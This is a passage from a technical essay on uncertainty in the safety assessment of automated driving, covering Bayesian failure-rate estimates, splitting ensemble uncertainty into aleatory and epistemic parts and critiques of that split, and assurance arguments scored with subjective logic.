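Multiplying the means also requires that the team learned about each sensor separately. If the car instead had three identical cameras, and the team had tested one of them over 1,000 encounters without a miss, the average of p² would be 2/(1002 × 1003), about twice the square of the average of p. This is the same problem as with the relays, and it arises even if the cameras' misses have no physical cause in common.

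The estimate also depends on the starting assumption about p. Jeffreys' prior, another common choice among statisticians, gives (k + ½)/(n + 1), or a failure probability of about 0.57 in 100,000, roughly half the earlier estimate. The choice of prior, which is a matter of convention, makes this much difference because the data contain so few misses.

*The role of epistemic uncertainty in risk analysis* contains the broader objection that the prominence of probability theory has blurred the difference between variability and lack of information. A mean of 1/1002 can come from no misses in 1,000 encounters or from 99 misses in 100,198, but the team knows the sensor far better in the second case. Defenders of a single calculus can reply that the two cases have very different distributions of p, and that an analyst who keeps the whole distribution loses nothing. This reply seems sound as long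 as people pass on the distribution and not just its mean.

### From a list of hazards to an estimate of injuries

The sensor example leaves out how often a dangerous situation arises and how badly it ends. The full framework begins by defining the product and an acceptable level of risk. BMW's system should injure people less often than human drivers at each level of severity, with an additional safety factor. In the illustration, human drivers cause 150 severe or fatal injuries in a billion hours, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

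The team then lists hazards as pairs of a traffic situation and a wrong reaction by the car, regardless of cause. For instance, the car ahead steers round a vehicle that has stopped partly in the lane, and the automated car drives straight on. The team multiplies the frequency of the situation by the probabilities of the wrong reaction, of a collision and of an injury. If the situation occurs once in 50 hours, the car never reacts and always collides, and one collision in ten is fatal, the result is 0.002 deaths per hour. The team allows one death per billion hours for this hazard, so the car may fail in at most 5 of every 10 million such encounters. No single sensor is likely to achieve that, so the design uses three channels and a vote.

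Next the team identifies the uncertain quantities in the design, such as the distance at which each sensor detects the obstacle, and looks for conditions that affect them. Werling and colleagues call this factor screening. In their example, experts suggest four factors for one sensor: the stopped vehicle's offset from the lane, its angle, the speed of the automated car, and rain. The team first changes one factor at a time and keeps the others at their low setting. After 100 runs, only the offset and the speed appear to matter. The team then tries all 16 combinations of high and low settings, six times each. These 96 runs show that the angle matters too, and give estimates about a third more precise.

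The first plan missed the angle because of how the factors combine. Werling and colleagues generated the data from a formula, so the right answer is known:

y = 3 + x₁ − 2x₂ + 3x₃ − 2x₂x₃ + noise

Here y is the sensor's response, x₁ the offset, x₂ the angle and x₃ the speed, each coded as −1 for low and +1 for high. At low speed the two terms containing the angle cancel, so turning the vehicle makes no difference, but at high speed they add up to −4x₂. The first plan varied the angle only at low speed, so no number of repetitions would have revealed its effect.

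The team then works out which quantities depend on each other and records these links in a Bayesian network. Rain, for example, shortens detection distances and makes the road slippery, so analysts who model the two effects separately may underestimate the risk. A stochastic simulation draws a speed, a position for the stopped vehicle, three detection distances and the other quantities from the network, then calculates the collision speed and the probability of injury. After 100,000 repetitions, the example gives 5.6 severe or fatal injuries per 100,000 encounters, plus or minus 1.1. This margin covers only the error from the limited number of repetitions. At one encounter every 50 hours, the result is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, more than seven times the human rate for all hazards together.

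Sensitivity analysis then shows which inputs contribute most to the risk. In the example, the car's own speed matters most, while more accurate brake control would hardly help. Werling and colleagues reject a lower speed limit for the whole system because customers could then use it much less often. Instead, they limit how much faster the car may drive than the traffic beside it, because the fleet data show that vehicles stop partly in the lane when the next lane is congested.

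Engineers use the distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty when deciding how to reduce risk. They should improve the system if its own variability contributes most of the risk, and collect more data if a poor estimate does.

A risk estimate can include the effects of factors that nobody suggested. In another of the examples, a formula with three known factors explains about 48% of the variation in a sensor's detection distance (on a logarithmic scale), and the simulation treats the rest as random noise. Part of that noise could come from factors the experts overlooked. The risk estimate then includes their effect on this sensor as random variation, provided that they varied during the tests as they do on the road. If every test dummy wore the same jacket, for example, the noise does not include the effect of clothing.

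### The entry with no data behind it

The main objection to this approach concerns the last entry on Kaplan and Garrick's list, which covers scenarios that nobody has described. A team can stage the half-blocked lane 1,000 times on a test track, but it cannot stage these scenarios, so the hundredfold saving from testing the parts does not extend to them. The team must rely on the hours its cars have driven. Werling and colleagues estimate the rate of events over time as (k + 1)/T, where k is the number of events and T the number of hours. To bring the estimate for severe injuries from unlisted causes down to 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, a fleet would have to drive for nearly 7 million hours without such an injury, and this entry alone would then use up all of the acceptable risk.

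Werling and colleagues accept that no method of listing hazards is guaranteed to be complete, and that their estimates may omit some risks. Defenders of the two-kind view can answer the objection without putting a precise number on the last entry. The safety factor keeps the calculated risk below the human rate, which leaves room for risks the team has overlooked. The list of hazards also covers more than it seems to, because it doesn't specify causes. For example, "The car does not brake for an obstacle in its lane" includes obstacles that nobody has thought of, though its estimated frequency still comes from tests with familiar ones.

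Field monitoring is meant to catch much of the remainder. In an example from the framework, a team works around the clock to analyse every emergency manoeuvre in the customer fleet, and the company switches the system off on stretches of road where unexpected incidents cluster. Werling and colleagues report that BMW's system is operating within expected norms, but give no figures.

This answer is reasonable, but it depends on the margin being large enough, which the calculation cannot show. It also uses margins and monitoring to handle what the model lacks, and test data and simulation to handle the rest, much as Gansch and Adee ask. The remaining dispute is whether the overlooked risk is usually small enough for a margin to cover, and whether a team will find more of it by giving it a separate name.

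Companies could test the first of these with accident records. Before release, a company would publish the injury rate it expects from each listed hazard and the margin it has left for everything else. After release, independent investigators would check whether the model included the situation in which each injury or near miss occurred and the conditions that led to that situation. If the unlisted cases stayed within the margin for several different systems, even as traffic changed, two kinds and a safety factor would be enough. If the listed hazards caused about as many injuries as predicted but the unlisted ones repeatedly exceeded the margin, the records would support Gansch and Adee's position.

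The second would require comparing development teams with equal budgets. One team would spend its whole budget on the largest contributors in its sensitivity analysis, and the other would reserve part of it for finding things its model lacks. If the second team's cars later encountered fewer unforeseen situations on the road, the third kind of uncertainty would be useful for planning, even if calculations still used only two.

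## The case against sorting a learned model's uncertainty into kinds

In the examples so far, engineers decided which kind of uncertainty they were facing. Machine learning researchers have tried to make a trained model do this for each input. If this worked, the pedestrian detector could attach an aleatory and an epistemic number to each image, and its developers could use them to decide whether to buy a better camera or collect more images. Critics argue that the numbers are a poor guide to this choice, and some doubt that two kinds are enough to describe a model's uncertainty.

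The distinction came to machine learning from risk analysis and reliability engineering, according to *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026). Alex Kendall and Yarin Gal applied it to neural networks for computer vision in 2017, and a 2021 survey by Eyke Hüllermeier and Willem Waegeman made it widely known. By 2024 researchers were posting roughly one preprint a day with "aleatoric" (the usual spelling in this field) or "epistemic" in the title or abstract, according to *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025).

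### Splitting the uncertainty of an ensemble

A network that sorts images outputs a probability for each class. If it outputs 50/50, the image may be unclear, or the network may have learned too little about such images, and the output alone does not show which. Developers therefore train an ensemble, which is several copies of the network trained on the same data from different random starting parameters. The copies should agree where the data determine the answer and may differ elsewhere. *JUCAL* (2026), which presents a way of adjusting ensembles, treats the differences among the copies as a description of epistemic uncertainty and each copy's output as an estimate of aleatory uncertainty.

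The usual formula turns this idea into numbers:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(pₘ) + (1/M) Σ D(pₘ ‖ p̄)

Here M is the number of members, pₘ the probabilities from member m, p̄ their average and H the entropy. The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the members counts as aleatory. The last term counts as epistemic and measures how far the members lie from their average, with D(pₘ ‖ p̄) = Σ pₘ log₂(pₘ/p̄) summed over the classes. It is also called mutual information, because it equals the average information about the class gained by learning which member to use. *probly* (2026), a software library for comparing methods of this kind, still applies this split to ensembles of ten members.

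Suppose two networks sort obstacles into pedestrians and vehicles:

| Object in view | Network A (pedestrian/vehicle) | Network B (pedestrian/vehicle) | Total | Counted as aleatory | Counted as epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A distant blur | 50/50 | 50/50 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| A person on a cargo bike | 90/10 | 10/90 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| A kangaroo | 99/1 | 99/1 | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits | 0 |

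For the cargo bike, the average output is 50/50, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each network's own output has an entropy of −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits, and the disagreement between the networks makes up the remaining 0.53 bits.

The result for the blur looks right, but two networks that had learned nothing about an image might also both output 50/50, and the formula would again count the whole bit as aleatory. The total cannot exceed 1 bit with two classes, so nothing would be left to count as epistemic. The 0.47 bits of aleatory uncertainty for the cargo bike is also only an estimate. If the right output for such images were 50/50, the aleatory uncertainty would be 1 bit.

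The kangaroo is the most worrying case because both terms are close to zero although both networks are wrong. Each network's outputs have to add up to 100% over two classes, neither of which fits, and the networks happen to make the same error. Gansch and Adee would call this ontological uncertainty, and the formula has no term for it.

### Two words with too many meanings

Kirchhof and colleagues list seven schools of thought about what "aleatory" and "epistemic" mean, and use a small example to show that some of them contradict each other. In a coin version of the example, a learner estimates the probability of heads, and training leaves only two possibilities, that the coin always lands heads or that it never does. Researchers who equate epistemic uncertainty with disagreement among the remaining models would call it maximal, since the two models predict opposite results. Those who measure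 it by the number of models still plausible would call it nearly minimal, since the learner has ruled out all but two. Others measure it by how far an input lies from the training data, and the example doesn't give enough information to determine their answer.

Aleatory uncertainty has a similar problem. Suppose the detector's miss rate rises and then falls with the height of the sun, but the developers fit a straight line. Some error will remain however many images they collect. One school counts this error as aleatory because more data will not remove it, and another counts it as epistemic because fitting a curve would remove it. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen would let the modeller choose. Kirchhof and colleagues warn that a practitioner who labels the error aleatory may never try a curve.

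In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025) argue that the two words have to cover more than two quantities, including the spread of the data, the uncertainty of a prediction and the amount by which more data would reduce it. They propose to start from a decision instead. Someone has to choose an action a without knowing the true state z, and a loss function ℓ(a, z) gives the cost of each combination. Uncertainty is then the expected loss of the best available action under the current beliefs p:

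h(p) = minₐ E[ℓ(a, z)]

If the action is to name a single number and the loss is squared error, h is the variance. If the action is to state a probability for each outcome and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurs, h is the entropy.

The measure of uncertainty depends on the decision. Suppose an unnecessary stop has a loss of 1 and hitting a pedestrian has a loss of 100. If the probability of a pedestrian is 2%, the expected loss is 2 for driving on and 0.98 for braking. The car should brake, and the uncertainty, measured as the expected loss of the better action, is 0.98. If the probability is 50%, the car should still brake, but the uncertainty falls to 0.5. Entropy gives the opposite ranking, with 0.14 bits in the first case and 1 bit in the second.

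Bickford Smith and colleagues call uncertainty reducible to the extent that new data is expected to lower h. The reducible amount depends on which data the team collects. Another 1,000 hours on dry roads at noon may barely reduce the detector's uncertainty about low sun, while 50 hours at sunset may reduce it a great deal. The irreducible part is what would remain after unlimited data from a stated source. The researchers advise developers to put less weight on this split and to estimate how far a realistic amount of data would lower h, because nobody has unlimited data.

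From this point of view, the ensemble's two terms only estimate the reducible and irreducible parts of the uncertainty, possibly badly. Bickford Smith and colleagues tested the disagreement term in simulations simple enough for exact calculation. When the model had little data, the term was often far from the amount by which the uncertainty would eventually fall.

Their proposal would make developers say what they want an uncertainty estimate for, which seems a clear improvement. But it does not help with states nobody anticipated, such as the kangaroo, because the decision-maker has to list the possible states and assign a loss to each.

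### Mistakes that the formula counts as chance

Waegeman, who co-wrote the 2021 survey, is now one of the critics. In *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue that the usual methods wrongly count a model's systematic errors as noise in the data.

Suppose a network estimates the distance to a pedestrian and also outputs a variance meant to represent the noise. Training adjusts this variance to match the squared errors in the data. If the true noise has a variance of 1 m² and the network's estimates are always 2 m too long, the squared errors average 1 + 2² = 5 m². The network therefore outputs a variance of about 5 m², all of which counts as aleatory, although four fifths of it comes from a mistake that developers could correct. If every member of an ensemble makes the same mistake, the members agree and the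 epistemic term stays near zero. Such errors survive training partly because developers keep networks from following the training data too closely.

Jiménez and colleagues demonstrated this with artificial data, for which they knew the true curve and noise. The curve oscillated quickly on the left with almost no noise, and was smooth but noisy on the right. An ensemble of ten networks failed to fit the oscillations. On the left, where there was little noise and much left to learn, it estimated high aleatory uncertainty and low epistemic uncertainty.

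Jiménez and colleagues also showed that an ensemble misses part of the epistemic uncertainty even without a systematic error. All its members learn from the same data, so their disagreement reflects the randomness in training but not how the result would change with a different sample. To measure both, the researchers drew 20 datasets from the same source and trained ten networks on each. The predictions of these 200 networks varied more than the ensemble's epistemic term suggested, and the other methods tested also underestimated the variation. They recommend treating epistemic scores as lower bounds and checking for systematic errors separately, for instance with data held back from training.

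This matters for the detector because its developers planned to use the uncertainty estimates to decide what to buy. They might respond to a high aleatory estimate by buying a new camera when they should change the network instead.

### Experiments on separation

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, compared 19 methods of estimating uncertainty, mostly on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each of the twelve methods that produce a spread of predictions to which the entropy formula applies, they ranked the images once by the aleatory term and once by the epistemic term. The correlation between the two rankings (1 if identical, 0 if unrelated) was between 0.78 and 0.99. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods.

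Some correlation is unavoidable because unclear images are also rare in ImageNet. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated this part at no more than 0.45, using disagreement among human labellers to measure how unclear an image is. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between two scores, one taken from an ordinary network's output and the other measuring how far an image lies from the training images in a network's internal representation. The distance score was the best at detecting corrupted images, but it was also the only score fitted to corruptions of that strength, and it lost its lead on stronger ones.

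De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, object that a high correlation between the two estimates does not prove that the separation has failed. If unclear images are also unfamiliar, even perfect estimates will be correlated. For a clean separation, they require each estimate to follow its own kind of uncertainty (consistency) and not to respond when only the other kind changes (orthogonality).

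To test this, they changed one kind at a time. They trained networks on between 1% and 100% of the data, which should change epistemic uncertainty and leave aleatory uncertainty alone. They also shuffled between 0% and 100% of the labels, which should do the opposite. The loss of accuracy in each experiment served as the measure of the true change. Their error score is

¼ (|ρ(a, A) − 1| + |ρ(e, E) − 1| + |ρ(a, E)| + |ρ(e, A)|)

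where ρ is the correlation, a and e are the two estimates, and A and E are the true aleatory and epistemic changes. A perfect separation scores 0. A method that simply reported the total uncertainty twice could follow both changes perfectly and would then score 0.5, which is a useful yardstick.

Averaged over four datasets, ensembles with the entropy formula scored 0.43, and the best of the four network types tested scored 0.36. An alternative formula from Kendall and Gal's line of work scored between 0.51 and 0.73, so it did no better than reporting the total twice. Nearly all the methods were consistent in their aleatory estimates, and the errors came mostly from a lack of orthogonality.

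The error on ImageNet was lower, at 0.25 for an ensemble trained from scratch. Its epistemic estimate followed the size of the dataset and hardly responded to shuffled labels, with a correlation of 0.015, but its aleatory estimate responded to the size of the dataset almost as strongly as to the labels. De Jong and colleagues also fine-tuned an ensemble from a network already trained on other images, a common way to save data and computing time. Its error on CIFAR-10 was 0.55, compared with 0.33 for an ensemble trained from scratch. So at best one of the two estimates measures the kind of uncertainty it is meant to, and whether it does depends on how the developers trained the networks.

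Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) show in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* that arithmetic prevents a small ensemble from producing every combination of aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. If two networks have an average output of 95/5, the total uncertainty is 0.29 bits. The epistemic share is largest when one network outputs 100/0 and the other 90/10, but even then the aleatory term is 0.23 bits and the epistemic term 0.05, or 18% of the total. With ten networks and the same average, the epistemic share can reach 65%, when nine output 100/0 and one outputs 50/50. For a small, confident ensemble, the decomposition therefore has to class most of the remaining uncertainty as aleatory.

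Larger networks tend to be more confident. When Christensen and colleagues enlarged the networks from 4 million to 41 million parameters, the epistemic share of uncertainty fell to about 20%, though they do not think the arithmetic is the only cause. A developer might conclude from this drop that the larger network had little left to learn.

None of these experiments tests everything a car would need. De Jong and colleagues measured averages over whole datasets, but a car has to act on single images. A test of clean separation would have to check that blurring one image raises only its aleatory number, and that removing similar images from the training data raises only its epistemic number. It would also need the right probabilities for each image, so that systematic errors count as epistemic. Paplhám and colleagues approximate these probabilities by using images that many people have labelled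 and taking the share of votes for each class as the truth. But if the labellers must choose between "pedestrian" and "vehicle", their votes cannot show that the right class is missing.

### Is domain uncertainty the same as ontological uncertainty?

Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, want to add a third source. Both terms of the entropy formula describe uncertainty about the class y of an input x, and take for granted that x is the sort of input the network should be classifying. Aldomà and colleagues use "domain uncertainty" for the question of how plausible x itself is, given the training data 𝒟. They would estimate the joint probability

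p(x, y | 𝒟) = p(x | 𝒟) · p(y | x, 𝒟)

An ordinary classifier supplies only the last factor. For the kangaroo, that factor assigns a high probability to "pedestrian", but p(x | 𝒟) should be low because the training data contained nothing like it.

In one experiment, ensembles of five small networks were trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a mixture of 80% CIFAR-10 images and 20% photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. Kendall and Gal had expected epistemic uncertainty to rise for inputs outside the training data and aleatory uncertainty not to. But the house numbers did not have systematically higher epistemic scores than the CIFAR-10 images. Many of the images with high total uncertainty were house numbers, but many others were CIFAR-10 images.

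Aldomà and colleagues then discarded the most uncertain images and measured the accuracy on the rest. Discarding by the epistemic score gave the lowest accuracy, and the aleatory score did better. Weighting the network's confidence by the true p(x) did best, but no car would have the true p(x). The comparison also puts the epistemic score at a slight disadvantage, because the networks were right on only about 68% of the ordinary images, so a good score had to identify unclear images as well as foreign ones.

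Domain uncertainty differs from Gansch and Adee's ontological uncertainty, although the two are similar and Aldomà and colleagues speak of "unknown unknowns" when all members of an ensemble are confidently wrong. A pedestrian in a sandstorm may look like nothing in the training data, so domain uncertainty is high, but nothing is ontologically uncertain if the developers know about sandstorms and only lack recordings of them. Conversely, if the labellers overlooked everyone sitting on the kerb, the training data may still be full of such scenes. A new one then looks ordinary and p(x | 𝒟) is high, but the system still lacks something that matters.

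Ontological uncertainty concerns what a model leaves out, and p(x | 𝒟) comes from another model, which can also leave things out. Aldomà and colleagues acknowledge that p(x | 𝒟) is hard to estimate, citing work by Eric Nalisnick and others in which networks trained to estimate p(x) gave unfamiliar images a higher probability than images like their training data. Later work linked this to the unfamiliar images being simpler. Domain uncertainty is therefore better understood as a way to notice some effects of ontological uncertainty while the car is driving. Developers who measure it already know that unfamiliar inputs will come, even if they cannot say which.

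Aldomà and colleagues also concede that their joint probability does not show where the uncertainty comes from. A low value may reflect an odd input, an unclear image or a poorly trained network.

### Why the scores can be useful anyway

Defenders of sorting uncertainty into kinds can accept most of these results and still use the scores. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) names three uses: flagging unfamiliar inputs, abstaining from doubtful predictions, and choosing which data people should label next. A score can be good enough for one of these uses even if it does not isolate one kind of uncertainty.

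Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, make this case by matching the score to the task. To decide when a model should abstain, they recommend total uncertainty, calculated with the same loss used to evaluate the predictions. For flagging unfamiliar inputs, the disagreement term worked best in their tests. It did not in those of Aldomà and colleagues, so its value seems to depend on the networks and the exact task. For choosing data to label, the best results came from a score that counts disagreement only if it affects the choice of class. If one network gives "pedestrian" a probability of 90% and another gives it 60%, both choose "pedestrian", so this score is zero and a new label is unlikely to change the decision.

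Even Bickford Smith and colleagues found the disagreement term useful for choosing data. Choosing images by this term led to better models than choosing those with the highest total entropy, although total entropy better predicted how far uncertainty would fall in the long run. They explain that the term tracks how much information the next label would give about the model's parameters, which is the short-term quantity needed to choose the next batch of images.

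Paplhám and colleagues show when a separation would be worth having. Suppose a system can pass difficult images to a person. If it wants to avoid as many errors as possible, it should pass on the images with the highest total uncertainty. But a person cannot help with an image that shows nothing, so it may want to pass on those where the network does worse than the best possible predictor would. For any mixture of these aims, they prove that the best score has the form

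(1 − λ)A + λE

where A and E are the true aleatory and epistemic uncertainties and λ lies between ½ and 1. At λ = ½ only the total matters, and a poor separation does no harm. At λ = 1 everything depends on isolating the epistemic part. When they compared 14 methods on images with repeated human labels, some that came out near the top by one criterion came out near the bottom by another.

Developers may also get a better separation by building it into the model. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), one part of a language model learns directly from disagreement among human labellers, while several other parts supply the epistemic estimate. Removing the part trained on human disagreement lowered the aleatory estimate's correlation with that disagreement from 0.79 to 0.36 and did not change the epistemic estimate. This approach needs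 several labels for every example, which makes the data more expensive.

On this evidence, the entropy formula is a reasonable way to choose data but a poor way to diagnose problems. The critics have not refuted the distinction that engineers draw when they plan their work, since a team can know that it has no recordings of low sun without using a network. But the experiments cast doubt on whether the team can use the detector's output to identify which kind of problem it has, and the kangaroo example shows that the output may not reveal any problem at all.

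### What language-model agents could do instead

Kirchhof and colleagues direct their criticism mainly at agents built on large language models, which converse with people. If someone asks such an agent when the first Harry Potter film came out, the answer depends on the country. No amount of training would settle which date the person wants from the question alone, so the uncertainty looks aleatory. But the agent can ask which country the person means, and the reply removes the uncertainty as if it had been epistemic, so whether the uncertainty is reducible depends on what the agent does next.

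They therefore propose three lines of research that do not rely on the two kinds. The first is underspecification, where the person has not supplied all the information or has not made the task clear. They cite a finding that 56% of the test questions in a collection of real Google queries were ambiguous in some way. The second is interactive learning, in which the agent works out which follow-up questions are worth the person's time, without asking about things the person cannot know or has already mentioned. The third is how agents express the uncertainty that remains. An agent could describe the competing answers, explain why it cannot decide between them and name the information that would help, instead of giving a percentage. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a companion blog post, would keep the two terms as rough labels but asks researchers to state which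 source of uncertainty they mean and which task they want to solve.

A car can do something similar to asking by slowing down for a blurred shape. This gives it time to take more images from a shorter distance, so uncertainty that is irreducible for one image may be gone a second later. The proposal to replace numbers with explanations suits cars less well, because a brake controller cannot act on a written explanation. Kirchhof and colleagues accept that numbers are preferable when the recipient is another automated system.

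## The case for locating uncertainty in the safety argument

Whoever decides whether a car with the pedestrian detector may go on sale relies on an assurance argument, a structured and reviewable case that links evidence and assumptions to the claim that a system is acceptably safe. In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd (2023) use "assurance uncertainty" to mean a lack of knowledge about whether such an argument is complete and valid. On this view, low sun, rough estimates and missing classes of object matter for the release to the extent that they weaken the argument. Burton has since developed the view with Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2026).

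Burton and Herd borrow a distinction that the economist Frank Knight made in 1921. Under certainty, people know the consequences of every option. Under risk, they know the possible futures and their probabilities, and under uncertainty they know only the possible futures. Where certainty is impossible, safety assurance should make releasing a system a decision under risk. The decision to release a detector that lacks a class for some road user fits none of Knight's categories, because the developers do not know all the possible futures.

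### From the street to the argument

Burton and Herd trace assurance uncertainty to the environment, the observations and the technical system. City traffic is too complex to model completely, sensors capture it with noise and a limited field of view, and the algorithms that interpret the sensor data have gaps. For a learned component, the corresponding origins are the input space and task, the data, and the model. Reviewers may see only one number, such as a detector's recall, the share of pedestrians it finds. That number depends on which pedestrians the developers considered, which streets they filmed, how well the labellers worked and how the network behaves on inputs that fall between the test images.

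The environment and the task also create what Burton and Herd, following earlier work by Bergenhem and others, call the semantic gap between intended and specified behaviour. It opens when people's unstated and ambiguous intentions are more varied than the written specification. For example, people want the car not to hit anyone, but the requirement reads "detect a pedestrian in the road". Burton (2022) points out in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* that engineers must still decide what characterises a pedestrian, from what distance and behind how much cover the detector should find one, and how many misses in a row are tolerable. Their definition may exclude someone lying on the road, whom people would still want the car to avoid. The gap widens as machines take over decisions from people, because human drivers use knowledge that nobody had to specify, such as expecting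 a child to follow a ball into the street.

Nolte and colleagues redraw Burton and Herd's diagram with "risk" in place of assurance uncertainty, because a general standard on risk management defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. This loses the useful distinction between how safe a car is and how well its makers can show that it is safe. Makers may argue persuasively that a dangerous car is safe. A car may also be safe although its makers cannot show it, in which case more testing would reduce the assurance uncertainty without making anybody safer.

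### The safety contract

Burton and Herd write the claim that an assurance argument should support as a contract:

∀i ∈ I: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

For every input i in the set of possible inputs I, if i meets the assumptions A, then the output M(i) of the model must meet the guarantees G. For the detector, A might require a clean lens and a person within 50 metres, and G might require the software to report that person. No realistic learned component meets such a contract for every input, so the condition for release is that it does so often enough:

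Σ P(i) over inputs that meet A and G ÷ Σ P(i) over inputs that meet A ≥ AC

Here P(i) is the probability of meeting input i in the operational design domain, and AC is the acceptance criterion, the lowest tolerable probability that the guarantees hold.

Nobody knows P for city traffic, so developers calculate the share of failures among the test inputs that meet A. Burton calls this share a proxy because it weights every test input equally, while some inputs are much more common on the road than others.

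Suppose the detector misses 1 person in 1,000 in ordinary light and 50 in 1,000 in glare, and that the acceptance criterion (AC) is 99%. If a tenth of the test images contain glare, the measured failure rate is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0059, so the detector passes with 99.4%. If customers drive west every evening and meet 30% of pedestrians in glare, the failure rate in use is 0.7 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.0157, and the same detector achieves only 98.4%. Testing on ten times as many images with the same share of glare would make the team more certain of the 99.4% figure, which would still be wrong for these customers.

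The proxy also measures something other than what the contract guarantees, which is that the car avoids hazardous actions. Developers cannot observe this in a set of images. *Can you trust your ML metrics?* (Herd and Burton, 2024) therefore describes the problem as using measurable properties such as recall to infer how often the guarantees hold. Burton and Herd call the unknown difference between the estimated and actual failure rates the "assurance gap". Statistics can close part of this gap, and closing the rest depends on qualitative reasons for believing the assumptions.

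### Four levels of uncertainty

Burton and Herd grade these reasons using a hierarchy from the economist Sheila Dow. Each level concerns the knowledge that the level below takes for granted. The examples in the last column apply the hierarchy to the detector.

| Dow's level | What is uncertain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | An outcome that varies by chance; its variance measures the uncertainty | Whether low sun will shine into the lens at the next crossing |
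| **2** | A probability, often with a confidence interval around it | The miss rate in glare, estimated from a few hundred images |
| **3** | Whether the evidence for the probability is complete and relevant | Whether the test images resemble the streets where customers drive |
| **4** | Whether people understand the structure that produces the outcomes | Whether the list of classes and conditions is the right one |

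A second scale, from the philosophers Richard Bradley and Mareile Drechsler, describes how hard it is to make a judgement at any level. Under certainty, people know everything relevant about the system. Under mild uncertainty, they know enough to make a precise judgement, such as a probability. Under severe uncertainty, they can make only a partial or imprecise judgement, and in ignorance they can make none. Burton and Herd would have high confidence in an argument with only mild uncertainty at all four levels.

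They place ontological uncertainty at level 4, where the judgement is severe or impossible. It is "unmanageable" from within the system, and only someone with other knowledge of the system and its surroundings can resolve it. Gansch and Adee treat ontological uncertainty as a third kind, but here it is a position on two scales, much as Walker and colleagues treated it as a level of ignorance. Aleatory uncertainty roughly corresponds to level 1, and epistemic uncertainty to levels 2 and 3. However, Dow's first level treats chance as inherent in reality, whereas Gansch and Adee make it depend on the model.

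The scales help reviewers ask for the right evidence. Burton and Herd apply them to a neural network that recognises pedestrians, following an earlier proposal by Hawkins and others to examine an argument's context, evidence and inferences separately. The description of the input space rates poorly because nobody fully understands what makes something a pedestrian. The evidence for it is only qualitative, with severe uncertainty and possibly ignorance at level 4. More test images of the same sort would not help. Burton and Herd suggest requiring the system to detect every obstacle, human or not, or making narrower assumptions about the environment.

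A weakness of this grading is that a team can report ignorance at level 4 only if it suspects that its list is incomplete. A team that has never thought of electric scooters may therefore honestly grade its uncertainty as mild.

Burton and Herd concluded in 2023 that a convincing safety argument may be possible if developers understand the system well but not the environment, or the task well but not the network. If the environment, the task and the system are all highly uncertain, they call such an argument "not conceivable based on current methods and technologies". They base this judgement on analysis, not an experiment.

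### Discounting 40,000 test results

Some of these doubts can enter a calculation. *Can you trust your ML metrics?* does this with subjective logic, a calculus that combines probabilistic logic with evidence theory. Evidence theory, also called the Dempster–Shafer calculus, can assign belief to a set of possibilities without dividing it among them. In subjective logic, an opinion about a claim therefore has three parts that add up to 1: belief b, disbelief d and uncommitted uncertainty u. After r passes and s failures,

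b = r/(r + s + 2), d = s/(r + s + 2), u = 2/(r + s + 2)

The estimated probability of a pass is b + au, where the base rate a is the share of the uncommitted part u that counts in favour of the claim. The base rate is usually ½, which makes the estimate (r + 1)/(r + s + 2). Werling and colleagues obtained the same formula by treating all probabilities as equally likely at the start.

Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements*, use subjective-logic opinions to judge whether a learned component meets its safety requirements. Suppose the component must achieve a recall of 98%, and it passes 39,800 tests and fails 200. Its measured recall is 99.5%, and the opinion consists of belief b = 0.99495, disbelief d = 0.00500 and uncertainty u = 0.00005. The lower end of the 95% interval is about 99.4%, so the component appears to meet its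 target easily.

But some labels may be wrong, and the test images may not represent the road. Subjective logic treats the test result as testimony and discounts it by the belief t that the testimony is trustworthy:

b′ = tb, d′ = td, u′ = 1 − t(b + d)

Any reduction in belief and disbelief is added to uncertainty. Suppose the team's belief is 0.995 in the labels and 0.99 in the representativeness of the images. Then t = 0.995 × 0.99 = 0.98505, which gives b′ = 0.9801, d′ = 0.0049 and u′ = 0.0150. The estimate falls to 0.9801 + ½ × 0.0150 = 0.9876, or 98.76%.

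With these values the lower end of the interval drops to about 96%, well below the target. The drop is this large because u also determines how much evidence an opinion represents. An uncertainty of 0.0150 corresponds to 2/0.0150 − 2, or about 131 tests, so doubts totalling 1.5% have greatly reduced the weight of the 40,000 tests. Running 400,000 tests with the same recall would leave the estimate at 98.76%, so the team would do better to check the labels and compare its images with the road.

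Herd and Burton tried the method on a network trained to recognise German traffic signs. It found 470 of the 480 construction-site signs in the test set, a recall of 98%. Allowing only for the small sample, the lower end of the 95% interval was 95.6%. A further allowance for calibration, which is how well the network's predicted probabilities match its results, lowered it to 94%. They then varied the assumed coverage, the share of combinations of conditions, such as rain and time of day, that the data contain. The lower end fell to 91% at 99% coverage and to 70% at 90% coverage.

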